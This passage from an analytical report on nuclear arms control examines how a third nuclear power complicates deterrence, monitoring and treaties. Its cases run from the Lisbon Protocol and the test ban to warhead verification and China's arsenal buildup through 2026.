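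If fighting destroyed more than a third of the total, an equal split would be safe, because no pair could end up with more than the 67 units it already had. Nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the example is a better guide to diplomatic pressure or an arms race than to nuclear war. In those contests, two states can combine against a third with much smaller losses.

It is harder to say which states would ally. Motin (2024) studied three ancient systems with three great powers each, including China's Three Kingdoms period, and found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. Today, that would suggest an alliance of Russia and China against the United States. Three cases from before gunpowder are weak evidence for a general rule, but even the possibility of such an alliance matters for arms control. A limit that the United States would accept against Russia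 alone may seem inadequate if China might side with Russia.

### Adding an observer

In the models so far, others either notice cheating or do not. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whether they notice depends partly on the state being watched. One state, the monitor, makes offers to a second, which can open itself to inspection and can try to build new weapons in secret. Each attempt costs something and has some chance of success. The monitor may detect a failed attempt, and is more likely to if the second state is open. Opening up may also help the monitor in a war or an arms race, which is how the model represents the trade-off between transparency and security.

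In simplified form, and leaving aside the discounting of future rounds, the second state will keep to an agreement if

(chance that cheating comes to light) × (value of the agreement) ≥ (chance of success) × (gain from new weapons) − (cost of trying)

Suppose that a secret programme costs 0.1 units a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success each year. Success is worth 6 units more than being caught, and the agreement is worth 1 unit more than an arms race. The expected gain from success, minus the programme's cost, is then 0.5 units. A successful programme always comes to light, so the monitor needs a 44 per cent chance of detecting an unsuccessful one to deter cheating. If the agreement were worth 2 units more than an arms race, a 17 per cent chance would be enough. The monitor doesn't need certainty in either case, because a side caught cheating would lose the benefits of the agreement.

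An agreement must allow enough openness to detect violations, but not so much that the monitor would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible if and only if some level of openness meets both conditions. Where inspection reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible in the model, even if the other side could arm very quickly. This follows from the assumption that inspectors can get as close as they need to, so the monitor loses no warning time under the agreement and both sides save the cost of an arms race.

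Secrecy therefore does not prove that a state is cheating. In the Coe and Vaynman appendix, a state with no agreement keeps inspectors out even though everyone knows it is arming, because openness would only weaken its position in a conflict. Iraq in the late 1990s may be a real case of a state with little to hide. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, fearing that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

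The model has only two states, and its main results still hold when both can arm and inspect each other. Adding a third observer would affect the minimum and the maximum differently. It would help with detection. If two observers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a secret programme, at least one would catch it 51 per cent of the time, which is above the 44 per cent needed in the example. The benefit would be smaller if both relied on similar satellites, because they would tend to miss the same things, and it would disappear if they did not share what they found.

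Adding a third country to an inspection arrangement would usually increase the security risk to the state being inspected. A state that admits inspectors from two rivals has to consider what each could do with the information, and what they could do together. China might be willing to show a missile base to American inspectors but not to Indian ones, because China and India have a border dispute. Separate arrangements for each pair of countries would limit this risk, but would bring back the large number of monitoring relationships. A neutral inspectorate might work better if its staff could keep secrets.

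A third party also complicates the response to a violation. In a two-party treaty, the state that detects cheating can respond on its own evidence, but with three parties it may need to convince the third, which could mean revealing a satellite's abilities or an informant's position. Coe and Vaynman point out that publishing such evidence can make future cheating harder to detect, or make other states less willing to comply when they learn that someone has cheated. Even in a two-party treaty, the United States took four years to publicly name Russia's 9M729 missile.

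### Experiments on group size

Researchers have been running experiments with volunteers since the 1970s to test how group size affects cooperation. Zagare reports that in early experiments people cooperated significantly less in three-person prisoner's dilemmas than in two-person ones, and that cooperation kept falling as groups grew. Two of the researchers thought pairs differed in kind from larger groups.

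In a later experiment, reported in *Three Is a Crowd in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Grujić and colleagues, 2012), people played the game repeatedly in groups of two to five. Cooperation in pairs dipped at first and then climbed above 80 per cent, but it did not recover in this way in the larger groups. Players responded mainly to what had happened in the previous round, so the likely reason is the one Oye gave. In a pair, a player who stops cooperating sends a clear message to the other player, but in a group of three the same move also punishes a member who has done nothing wrong.

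A 1976 experiment by Bonacich and colleagues, which Zagare also describes, found "no simple relation between group size and cooperation". Larger groups cooperated more when the gain from universal cooperation rose faster than the size of the group. It does so in the fixed-benefit version of the dilemma, where each state's gain rises from 0.6 units with two states to 1.4 with three.

*Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015) tested fixed benefits more directly, by keeping each person's return from a contribution to a common fund the same as the group grew. When the return was low, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four. When it was high, larger groups contributed less, and pairs contributed the most. Under the simple theory, larger groups should have cooperated more easily in both cases. Pairs seem to have an advantage that the theory leaves out, probably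 because each player can see exactly whom to reward or punish.

The subjects in such experiments are usually students playing for small sums, often anonymously and without being allowed to talk. Governments negotiate for years, know who their rivals are, and can put pressure on one of them through trade or diplomacy without abandoning restraint towards the rest. These differences should make cooperation easier among three states than among three strangers in a laboratory. Other differences make it harder. Governments have to persuade generals, legislators and manufacturers to accept a policy, and they may not know for years what a rival has done, whereas students usually learn the result at the end of each round.

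The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often states would cooperate, and the 80 per cent figure should not be applied to arms control. They are better evidence that adding a third player can do harm by itself, because the people in the larger groups were no more hostile, unequal or secretive than those in the pairs. The harm seems to come largely from being unable to punish one player without hurting the others. A treaty among several nuclear powers could reduce it by letting members penalise a single violator, for example by withholding data from that state alone.

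## 1991–2018: treaties and inspections with more than two nuclear states

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The United States had signed START I with the Soviet government five months earlier and now had to deal with four governments. By the end of 1996, Russia was the only one of the four with nuclear weapons.

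### Four heirs to one arsenal

The warhead figures in the table are estimates for 1991 from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* (2020).

| State | Long-range warheads | Short-range warheads | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last long-range weapon left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 2,275 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | Uncertain | February 1994 | April 1995 |
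| Belarus | 100 | 725 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

Ukraine had more warheads than Britain, France and China combined. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), by an American diplomat who worked on the settlement, describes how Ukraine gave them up. In January 1992 American officials suggested two ways to save START I. The United States could sign a supplement with Russia and leave Russia to settle matters with its neighbours, or the two could sign one together with Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia preferred the first option but could not arrange it. On 23 May 1992 all five countries signed the Lisbon Protocol, which brought the four former Soviet states into START I. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states.

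The protocol had five signatories but kept the treaty two-sided. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty*, the four post-Soviet states jointly took over the Soviet Union's obligations and had to agree among themselves how to meet the limits and divide the costs. The United States still faced a single total on the other side, so nobody had to negotiate a ratio between American and Kazakh missiles.

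The newcomers' real power came from ratification. Russia's parliament refused to let START I take effect until all three neighbours had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the deeper cuts in START II had to wait as well. Belarus and Kazakhstan caused little difficulty, but Ukraine could now hold up both treaties. In return for its weapons, it wanted promises about its security, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how the dismantling was done.

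Ukraine's bargaining position was weaker than it looked. Shortly after independence, officers of the missile force in Ukraine spent a day with officials reviewing what keeping the weapons would involve. Ukraine had no test site and no source of tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's power and decays over time. Many of the missiles and warheads would wear out by the end of the 1990s, and replacing the Soviet support system would cost billions of dollars. The government kept the review private, perhaps because publishing it would have reduced what Ukraine could get for giving up the weapons.

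Ukraine and Russia nearly reached a settlement on their own. In September 1993 their presidents, Leonid Kravchuk and Boris Yeltsin, agreed that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START I. The deal collapsed almost at once, amid a dispute over whether a Ukrainian adviser had improperly struck out the word "all". In November the Ukrainian parliament ratified START I on terms that would have eliminated only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads.

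American officials then took the lead, and the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send Russia at least 200 warheads within ten months, and Russia agreed to send back reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in the same period. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money, so the United States paid it a $60 million advance for uranium that the Americans had already agreed to buy. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.

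The presidents put two further promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend at home. Yeltsin promised compensation for the short-range warheads that Ukraine had already returned. The two governments later settled that claim by cancelling $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. Russia wanted the compensation promise kept secret in case other former Soviet republics asked for the same. James Baker, the American secretary of state, had similarly been reluctant to offer Ukraine security promises because other states might expect them too.

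In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to consult if questions arose. American lawyers insisted on calling these promises "assurances", because a "guarantee" might imply a duty to defend Ukraine. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so American officials stated the distinction for the negotiating record. After Russia moved into Crimea in 2014, the United States and others accused it of breaking the memorandum (WFAE, *The Role Of 1994 Nuclear Agreement In Ukraine's Current State*, 2014).

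Pifer attributes the settlement to terms that met the minimum needs of all three countries. But in April 1993, while the talks were under way, Kravchuk told Georgia's leader that Moscow and Washington together "have been twisting my arms painfully", according to The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*. The two accounts are compatible. Neither Russia nor the United States had any reason to want a nuclear Ukraine, whereas in 1963 the superpowers had failed to act together against China's bomb because each had an ally to protect. Having the United States as a third party made this agreement easier, since it could pay for things that Russia could not or would not.

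Ukraine's disarmament is a weak precedent for limiting China or India, however, because Ukraine gave up an arsenal that it had inherited, could not fully control and could not afford to maintain. China and India built their arsenals deliberately and can replace what wears out.

### A test ban that needs 44 ratifications

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, began negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had not banned. In *Unfinished Business*, Johnson (2009) names scope, verification and entry into force as the critical issues.

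The negotiators largely solved verification. They designed a worldwide network of sensors to detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, as well as radioactive particles and gases. All members would have access to the data, so small countries would not have to rely on what Washington or Moscow chose to reveal. If the data suggested a secret test, any member could request an on-site inspection, which would need the approval of 30 of the 51 members of a council. In 1963, by contrast, the dispute had been over whether to allow three or seven visits. The network has detected all six of North Korea's tests, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

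Article XIV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires all 44 states on a list to ratify the treaty before it enters into force (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Negotiators chose countries that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The full list includes Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire as well as every country with nuclear weapons (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2018).

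The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* explains how the rule came about. The United States would have let the treaty take effect once the five recognised nuclear powers and a certain number of other states had ratified it. China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan join too, and Russia would not join without China. Britain also favoured the stricter rule. Each demand was reasonable, since a country that gives up testing wants its rivals to do the same, but together they gave every listed state a veto.

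India had already decided not to sign. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference on 20 June 1996 that India would accept no restraint while other countries refused to commit to eliminating their weapons, according to Outlook India's *In Isolation Ward Again*. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) reports that in the same speech she objected that the draft reflected the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States". She had a point, since the five nuclear-weapon states had learned from some 2,000 explosions. The National Institute of Advanced Studies' *India and the CTBT negotiations* reports that John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, had said a ban would "stop countries on the learning curve".

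Even so, India had said it would let others adopt the treaty. But once the draft required India's ratification before the treaty could take effect for anyone, India refused to let the conference forward the text to the UN General Assembly. Pakistan had said it would not sign until India approved. It softened this position during the summer, according to India Environment Portal's *In focus*, but has never signed.

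Australia and 127 co-sponsors got round India's veto by taking the text directly to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough to adopt it. The vote on 10 September 1996 was 158 to 3, with Bhutan and Libya joining India, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. All five recognised nuclear powers signed on the first day the treaty was open for signature, but its entry into force still depended on the 44-state rule.

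A rule that every state must ratify is hard to meet even when nearly all of them are willing. If each of 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for five states. In practice their decisions are not independent, because several of the holdouts are waiting for one another.

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India's prime minister justified the tests to President Clinton by pointing to China as well as Pakistan. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Eighteen of them had not yet done so, and the United Nations (1999) noted that the vote might put Russian and Chinese ratification in question. Russia ratified in 2000 anyway, but revoked its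 ratification in 2023 to match the American position. China has not ratified. Its hesitation makes India less likely to sign, and Pakistan is unlikely to bind itself before India does.

Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban treaty before it can enter into force had not done so as of August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). They were the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Egypt and Israel. The rivalry among India, Pakistan and China therefore accounts for only three of the nine. Domestic opposition in the United States and disputes in the Middle East account for much of the rest.

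The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has probably done some good even though it has not taken effect. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The end of the Cold War and better computer simulation also reduced the demand for testing. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Because the treaty is not in force, its inspections cannot be used to settle accusations of secret tests, including those that President Trump made against Russia and China.

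### The fissile-material treaty

The Conference on Disarmament has made even less progress on banning the production of fissile material for weapons (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that produce a nuclear explosion). A ban would cap how many bombs each country could build, and nobody would have to count warheads. India had co-sponsored the proposal with Canada, but in September 1996 Ghose told reporters that new production was not the main problem because so much material already existed (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996).

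Existing material is also the main point of dispute. Pakistan and many non-aligned countries wanted a treaty to cover stockpiles, according to the Acronym Institute, while the five recognised nuclear powers, Israel and India wanted to stop only future production. In March 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon drafted a negotiating mandate that left the question open, which allowed countries to agree to negotiate while postponing the dispute.

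A ban on future production would fix the ratio between countries' stockpiles on the day it took effect. If one country had enough material for 300 bombs and its rival enough for 150, neither could make more and the two-to-one ratio would last indefinitely. Pakistani officials argue that India's stock, including plutonium in its civilian programme, would give it this kind of permanent advantage. They objected more strongly after 2008, when the countries that control nuclear exports gave India an exemption that let it fuel its power reactors with imported uranium and keep more of its own for weapons.

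China has also complicated the talks. From 1999 to 2003 it refused to negotiate on fissile material unless the conference also negotiated on weapons in space, largely because it feared American missile defences. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have formally announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, but China never has. India watches China's stock of this material, and Pakistan watches India's. Even if a limit suited any two of these countries in relation to each other, one of them could still reject it because of the third.

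The conference set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, shortly after the Indian and Pakistani tests, but it met only briefly. In 2009 the members adopted a work plan, but Pakistan blocked them from carrying it out. The five recognised nuclear powers called for an immediate start to negotiations in 2011, 2012 and 2013, according to their statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). The talks had not produced a draft treaty by the end of 2018.

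Dropping the consensus rule would allow states to write a fissile-material treaty, but it would not resolve their dispute over stockpiles. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes how a group of states left a deadlocked UN forum in 2007 to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. They set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, and 111 states signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A fissile-material treaty agreed in this way would probably lack Pakistan. India would then have less reason to join, because Pakistan's production is what it most wants to stop.

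### Talks among the five recognised nuclear powers

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have held their own meetings on nuclear policy since 2009. Britain proposed the first meeting, which took place in London, and the five now take turns as chair. These talks avoid most of the procedural problems in Geneva because they involve only five governments and do not have to produce a binding text.

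The five states began with small steps. In 2012 American officials showed the others the centre that exchanges New START notifications with Moscow, and briefed them on activities at the former test site in Nevada. Russian and American officials also explained together how New START inspections were going. This gave China, France and Britain a rare look at a system they had never taken part in. China led work on a glossary of nuclear terms, which the group published in 2015. None of the five accepted any limits or inspections as a result of these steps.

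On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five countries issued a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words Reagan and Gorbachev had used in 1985. They also said that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. All five had never before endorsed the principle together, and the statement did not require them to ratify anything, share data or give inspectors access. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. The statement did not forbid either step, but its promise to reduce the risk of war had clearly not restrained Russia.

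Meetings continued, and in December 2024 officials discussed nuclear doctrines in Dubai under China's chairmanship. Thomas Countryman, a former American arms control official, writes in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that China treats the five-way talks as an adequate substitute for direct talks with the United States. If he is right, the five-way talks have given China a way to avoid bilateral ones. Sahil Shah, who covers Britain in the same series, is a little more positive. He finds the exchanges useful for basic familiarity but says they consist mostly of formal presentations and rarely test how one country might misread another.

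The five have not stayed united elsewhere either. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row, mainly over Iran's nuclear programme and the American-Israeli war against Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not part of the five-power talks, so the group cannot settle the South Asian part of the problem.

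### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors under New START counted covered objects on missiles. Deeper cuts, or cuts by states with small arsenals, would require inspectors to confirm that stored warheads are real and that their owner has dismantled them. A warhead's radiation shows what material it contains and can reveal its mass and shape. These details would help a rival plan defences against the warhead and might teach a non-nuclear state how to build one. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans helping non-nuclear states build nuclear weapons, giving international inspectors access is a legal problem as well as a military one.

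Russia's dealings with Ukraine show that a state's willingness to accept monitoring can depend heavily on who the monitors are. Moscow allowed Ukrainian experts to monitor the dismantling of the warheads Ukraine had returned, so that Ukraine could be sure nobody would reuse them. According to Pifer, Russian experts did not want to discuss the details in front of Americans, which encouraged Moscow to settle the arrangements with Ukraine alone. Ukrainian officers had served in the same Soviet missile forces, so they presumably had less to learn.

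An information barrier is a technical answer to this problem. The inspectors place a radiation detector beside a closed container, and a computer in a sealed box compares the readings with values that both sides have agreed in advance. The box then shows a green or red light and destroys the readings. For a plutonium warhead it might test three things:

- whether the object contains plutonium
- whether the plutonium is of the kind used in weapons, with no more than about one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239
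- whether its mass is above an agreed minimum

The host must be sure the box cannot leak or store secrets, and the inspectors must be sure the host has not rigged it to show green. One solution is for the two sides to build several identical boxes together. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take home and examine, while the host keeps the one that has been near a warhead.

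The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The agency would have confirmed that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, even while it was still in classified shapes. Specialists built prototypes that tested for the three properties above, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. The project ended without either country placing any classified material under inspection. The technical work was unfinished at that point, but it was further along than the political work. Both countries had new presidents with other priorities, and the governments had not settled whether material could ever be withdrawn from inspection or who would pay.

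In 2007, Britain and Norway began a joint project to study whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that warheads are dismantled. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear state and British specialists playing the visiting inspectors. The inspectors tracked a mock bomb through dismantling, using seals, cameras and a jointly built information barrier. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium, so no real secret was at risk.

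The exercise showed that a non-nuclear state could help to design and run such checks. It also exposed a gap, because seals and cameras can show that the object in the last container came from the first, but not that it was a genuine warhead. A lump of weapons plutonium could pass all three tests on the list above. Britain and Norway are also close allies, and neither had much reason to cheat or steal secrets. Britain described the results to the other four recognised nuclear powers in 2012.

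Comparing each warhead with one known to be genuine would make fakes easier to detect, but the comparison requires a secret reference measurement. In 2014 researchers at Princeton University proposed a way to avoid recording it. Neutrons pass through the warhead onto a set of detectors, each of which the host has secretly preloaded with the difference between an agreed total and the count expected from a genuine warhead. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one spot, the host preloads 700. A matching warhead brings every detector to 1,000, within random variation, so the inspectors see only a uniform pattern. They choose at random which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the one under test, so a host who preloads false values to hide a fake risks exposing it. The method still requires one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps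 taken from a deployed missile.

These techniques weaken the argument that adding inspecting countries must expose more secrets. A box that shows only a green light reveals no more to five countries than to one. But each country would want to examine the box for itself, and each host would want to check that it does not leak secrets. The equipment also cannot find undeclared warheads, which is a more serious problem where arsenals are small.

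### Do more parties mean weaker inspections?

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University tried to measure the strength of verification across 31 arms control agreements. They combined six variables into a scale from 0 to 100. The scores came from a two-day research event in April 2026.

| Variable | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of verification mechanisms | 2.0 |
| Depth of access for inspectors | 2.0 |
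| Whether inspections are automatic or a state can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Phases of a weapon's life that the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Independence of the inspectors | Lower |
| Provisions on national technical means | Lower |

The highest scores went to agreements between Washington and Moscow.

| Agreement | Negotiated by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Two states | 58.69 |
| New START | Two states | 56.84 |
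| INF Treaty | Two states | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Several states | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Several states | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Several states | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.82 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that many-party settings "produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons". They attribute the strong two-party systems to political symmetry, meaning that each side had the same incentive to demand access and the same ability to get it.

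The evidence that the number of parties matters is weak. The same two countries negotiated all three top-scoring treaties, and New START borrowed heavily from START I, so the three are closer to one case than to three. The same pair also signed SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the Moscow Treaty, none of which had inspection rules. START I got its strength from a two-party negotiation, but it survived the addition of three more parties. It had five parties by the time it took effect in 1994, and all five governments agreed on procedures for its inspection commission (Federation of American Scientists, *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*).

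The ranking also depends on the weights. Suppose that a two-party treaty averages 0.65 out of 1 on the four heavily weighted variables and a many-party treaty averages 0.55. The two-party treaty gets full marks for national technical means and none for independent inspectors, and the many-party treaty gets the reverse. If those two variables each have a weight of 1, the two-party treaty scores higher, by about 62 to 54. If independent inspectors have a weight of 2, the same as depth of access, the many-party treaty scores higher, by 58.5 to 55.5. There is a good case for the higher weight, because several rivals are more likely than two to need a neutral inspector.

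A treaty can also score low and still give inspectors broad access. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, although it lets its leading members inspect any station at any time. Antarctica has few buildings and no weapons to count, so it needs fewer kinds of check. The score is a better measure of how elaborate a system is than of whether it would catch a violation.

The Iran deal is a counterexample. It scores 30 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention but only about 10 fewer than START I, so many-party agreements can differ more from each other than from the best two-party one. Iran agreed to it in 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, stockpile no more than 300 kilograms, and let international inspectors monitor everything from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops.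 If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, five of the eight participants could vote to require it, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block the decision. The whole process could take no more than 24 days.

Several countries negotiated the Iran deal, but only Iran was inspected under it, so it provides little evidence about whether several rivals would accept inspection by one another. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but even strong verification did not create agreement on whether those limits were good enough, and the United States left the deal in May 2018.

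The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better test, because it applies the same rules to all its members. The 193 members have to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit weapons stores, destruction plants and ordinary chemical factories. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. China, India and Pakistan all belong, and accepted inspections despite the rivalry that obstructed the test ban and the fissile-material treaty. This is probably because the convention lets no member keep the weapons, and because chemical weapons mattered much less to their security than nuclear weapons did.

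The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both have nearly every country as members, but the biological one has no inspectors. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections when its basic terms were set in 1972, and the United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in a small space for legitimate reasons and destroy it quickly, while a chemical arsenal fills bunkers. Timing also mattered. Wan, Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although the number of countries hardly changed. Technology and political relations explain these differences much better than the number of members does.

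Large membership may still weaken enforcement. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. No member has ever used this unusually strong power. Each may prefer to leave the accusation to someone else, as Axelrod and Keohane predicted, or may fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Investigators concluded that Syrian government forces continued to use chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

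## 2019–2026: the attempt to bring China into limits

By 2018 China belonged to the treaties on non-proliferation and chemical weapons and had signed the test ban, but no agreement limited the size of its nuclear arsenal. Wu (2019), a Chinese arms control specialist, describes Washington's first attempt to change that. On 10 April 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Senate committee that the Trump administration wanted to include China in New START. China's foreign ministry replied that China would not take part in "any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement".

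New START was poorly suited to including China. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and China had about 290 warheads of all kinds. The same limit would have let China build a force five times as large, while a lower one would have required it to accept a permanently smaller force than the United States and Russia. Pompeo's proposal did not specify which limit would apply to China.

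In June 2020 the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs at talks with Russia in Vienna. The following month Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The United States continued negotiating with Russia alone, and late in 2020 the two governments agreed in principle to cap all their warheads. They never completed that deal, but in February 2021 they extended New START for five years. That month Kroenig and Massa (2021) argued in *Toward trilateral arms control* that future limits had to include China.

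### How fast China is building

Zhang (2026) reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that most of China's about 290 warheads in 2019 were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields and introduced new missiles for trucks and submarines. According to the US Defense Department, it has also begun preparing to launch on warning, that is, to fire its missiles while an attack is still on its way.

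SIPRI estimated that China had 620 warheads in January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the number at about 600 in July. Two of the same analysts worked on both estimates, so the gap presumably comes from how they count, not from a cut in China's arsenal. The official American figures in the table come from Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, Zhang, and a 2022 Defense Department report.

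| Date | US Defense Department | Independent analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | About 200 (2020) | About 290 (2019) |
| 2025–2026 | About 600 | 620 in January 2026, about 600 in July |
| 2030 | More than 1,000 | |
| 2035 | About 1,500 (projection made in 2022) | |

The forecast depends on the starting figure. If China went from 200 warheads to 600 in five years, it added 80 a year, and at that rate it would have about 1,000 in 2030. If it went from 290 to 620 in seven years, it added about 47 a year and would have about 850 at the end of 2030. The higher forecast is still plausible, because China has not built at a steady rate and has many silos left to fill.

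China's November 2025 white paper on arms control describes the country's arsenal as "at the minimum level required for national security" and repeats its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Some American officials and analysts think China wants parity, or a force for coercing its neighbours or fighting a limited nuclear war. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks China has kept its old standard of being able to strike back but now applies it to the United States instead of the Soviet Union. In the 1980s China stopped building once it could retaliate against Soviet cities, though it had almost no ability to strike the United States, which was then nearly an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force.

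On this view, American missile defences matter a great deal to a country with a small nuclear force. If China could aim 100 warheads at the United States, an American first strike destroyed 90 of them and missile defences stopped the other ten, China would be unable to retaliate. With 500 warheads and the same rate of loss, 50 would survive and 40 would get through. The same defences would hardly matter to Russia, which has a much larger force.

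Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon official, questions this explanation in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022). The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so a Chinese reaction around 2020 would have come very late. Silos are also easy to find and hit, which makes them a strange choice for a government worried about the survival of its arsenal.

The delay that Kroenig describes is shorter by Zhang's dates, and having many silos can offer some protection. Andrew Krepinevich, a defence strategist, writes in an essay for the Hudson Institute that an attacker must use at least two warheads, and perhaps four, to be sure of destroying one silo. Destroying all 320 would take 640 to 1,280 warheads, or 36 to 72 per cent of those the United States has deployed.

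Kroenig lists three other possible motives: China may want to target its rivals' nuclear forces, to deter American intervention if it attacks Taiwan, or simply to have an arsenal worthy of a superpower. The same missiles could serve any of these purposes, so satellite pictures of silos cannot show which one China has in mind. The motive matters for arms control because limits on American missile defences might persuade a government worried about survival to stop building, but would be much less likely to persuade one that wants superpower status.

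### The end of New START

The United States and China met once to discuss nuclear arms control, in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) explains why such refusals are tempting. When one government seems eager for talks, its rival can demand something in return for holding them. The more American officials stress the value of a hotline, for example, the more China can show its resolve by not answering. Weisiger adds that no recent crisis has frightened leaders as the Cuban missile crisis did. Both obstacles would exist even if the United States and China were the only nuclear powers. In 2026 officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of larger gatherings, but they discussed American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms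 Control Association.

When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he blamed Western support for Ukraine and complained that the treaty ignored British and French weapons. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but Albertson (2026) called the treaty a "hollow shell" without inspections or data.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for a year after its expiry if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *On Nuclear Disarmament*, Trump said "Sounds like a good idea to me" when asked about the offer on 5 October. The United States did not formally reply. *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford University's CISAC, points out that Putin did not offer to restore verification. American intelligence could have watched Russian silos and submarines from space,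 but it could not have counted the warheads inside the missiles.

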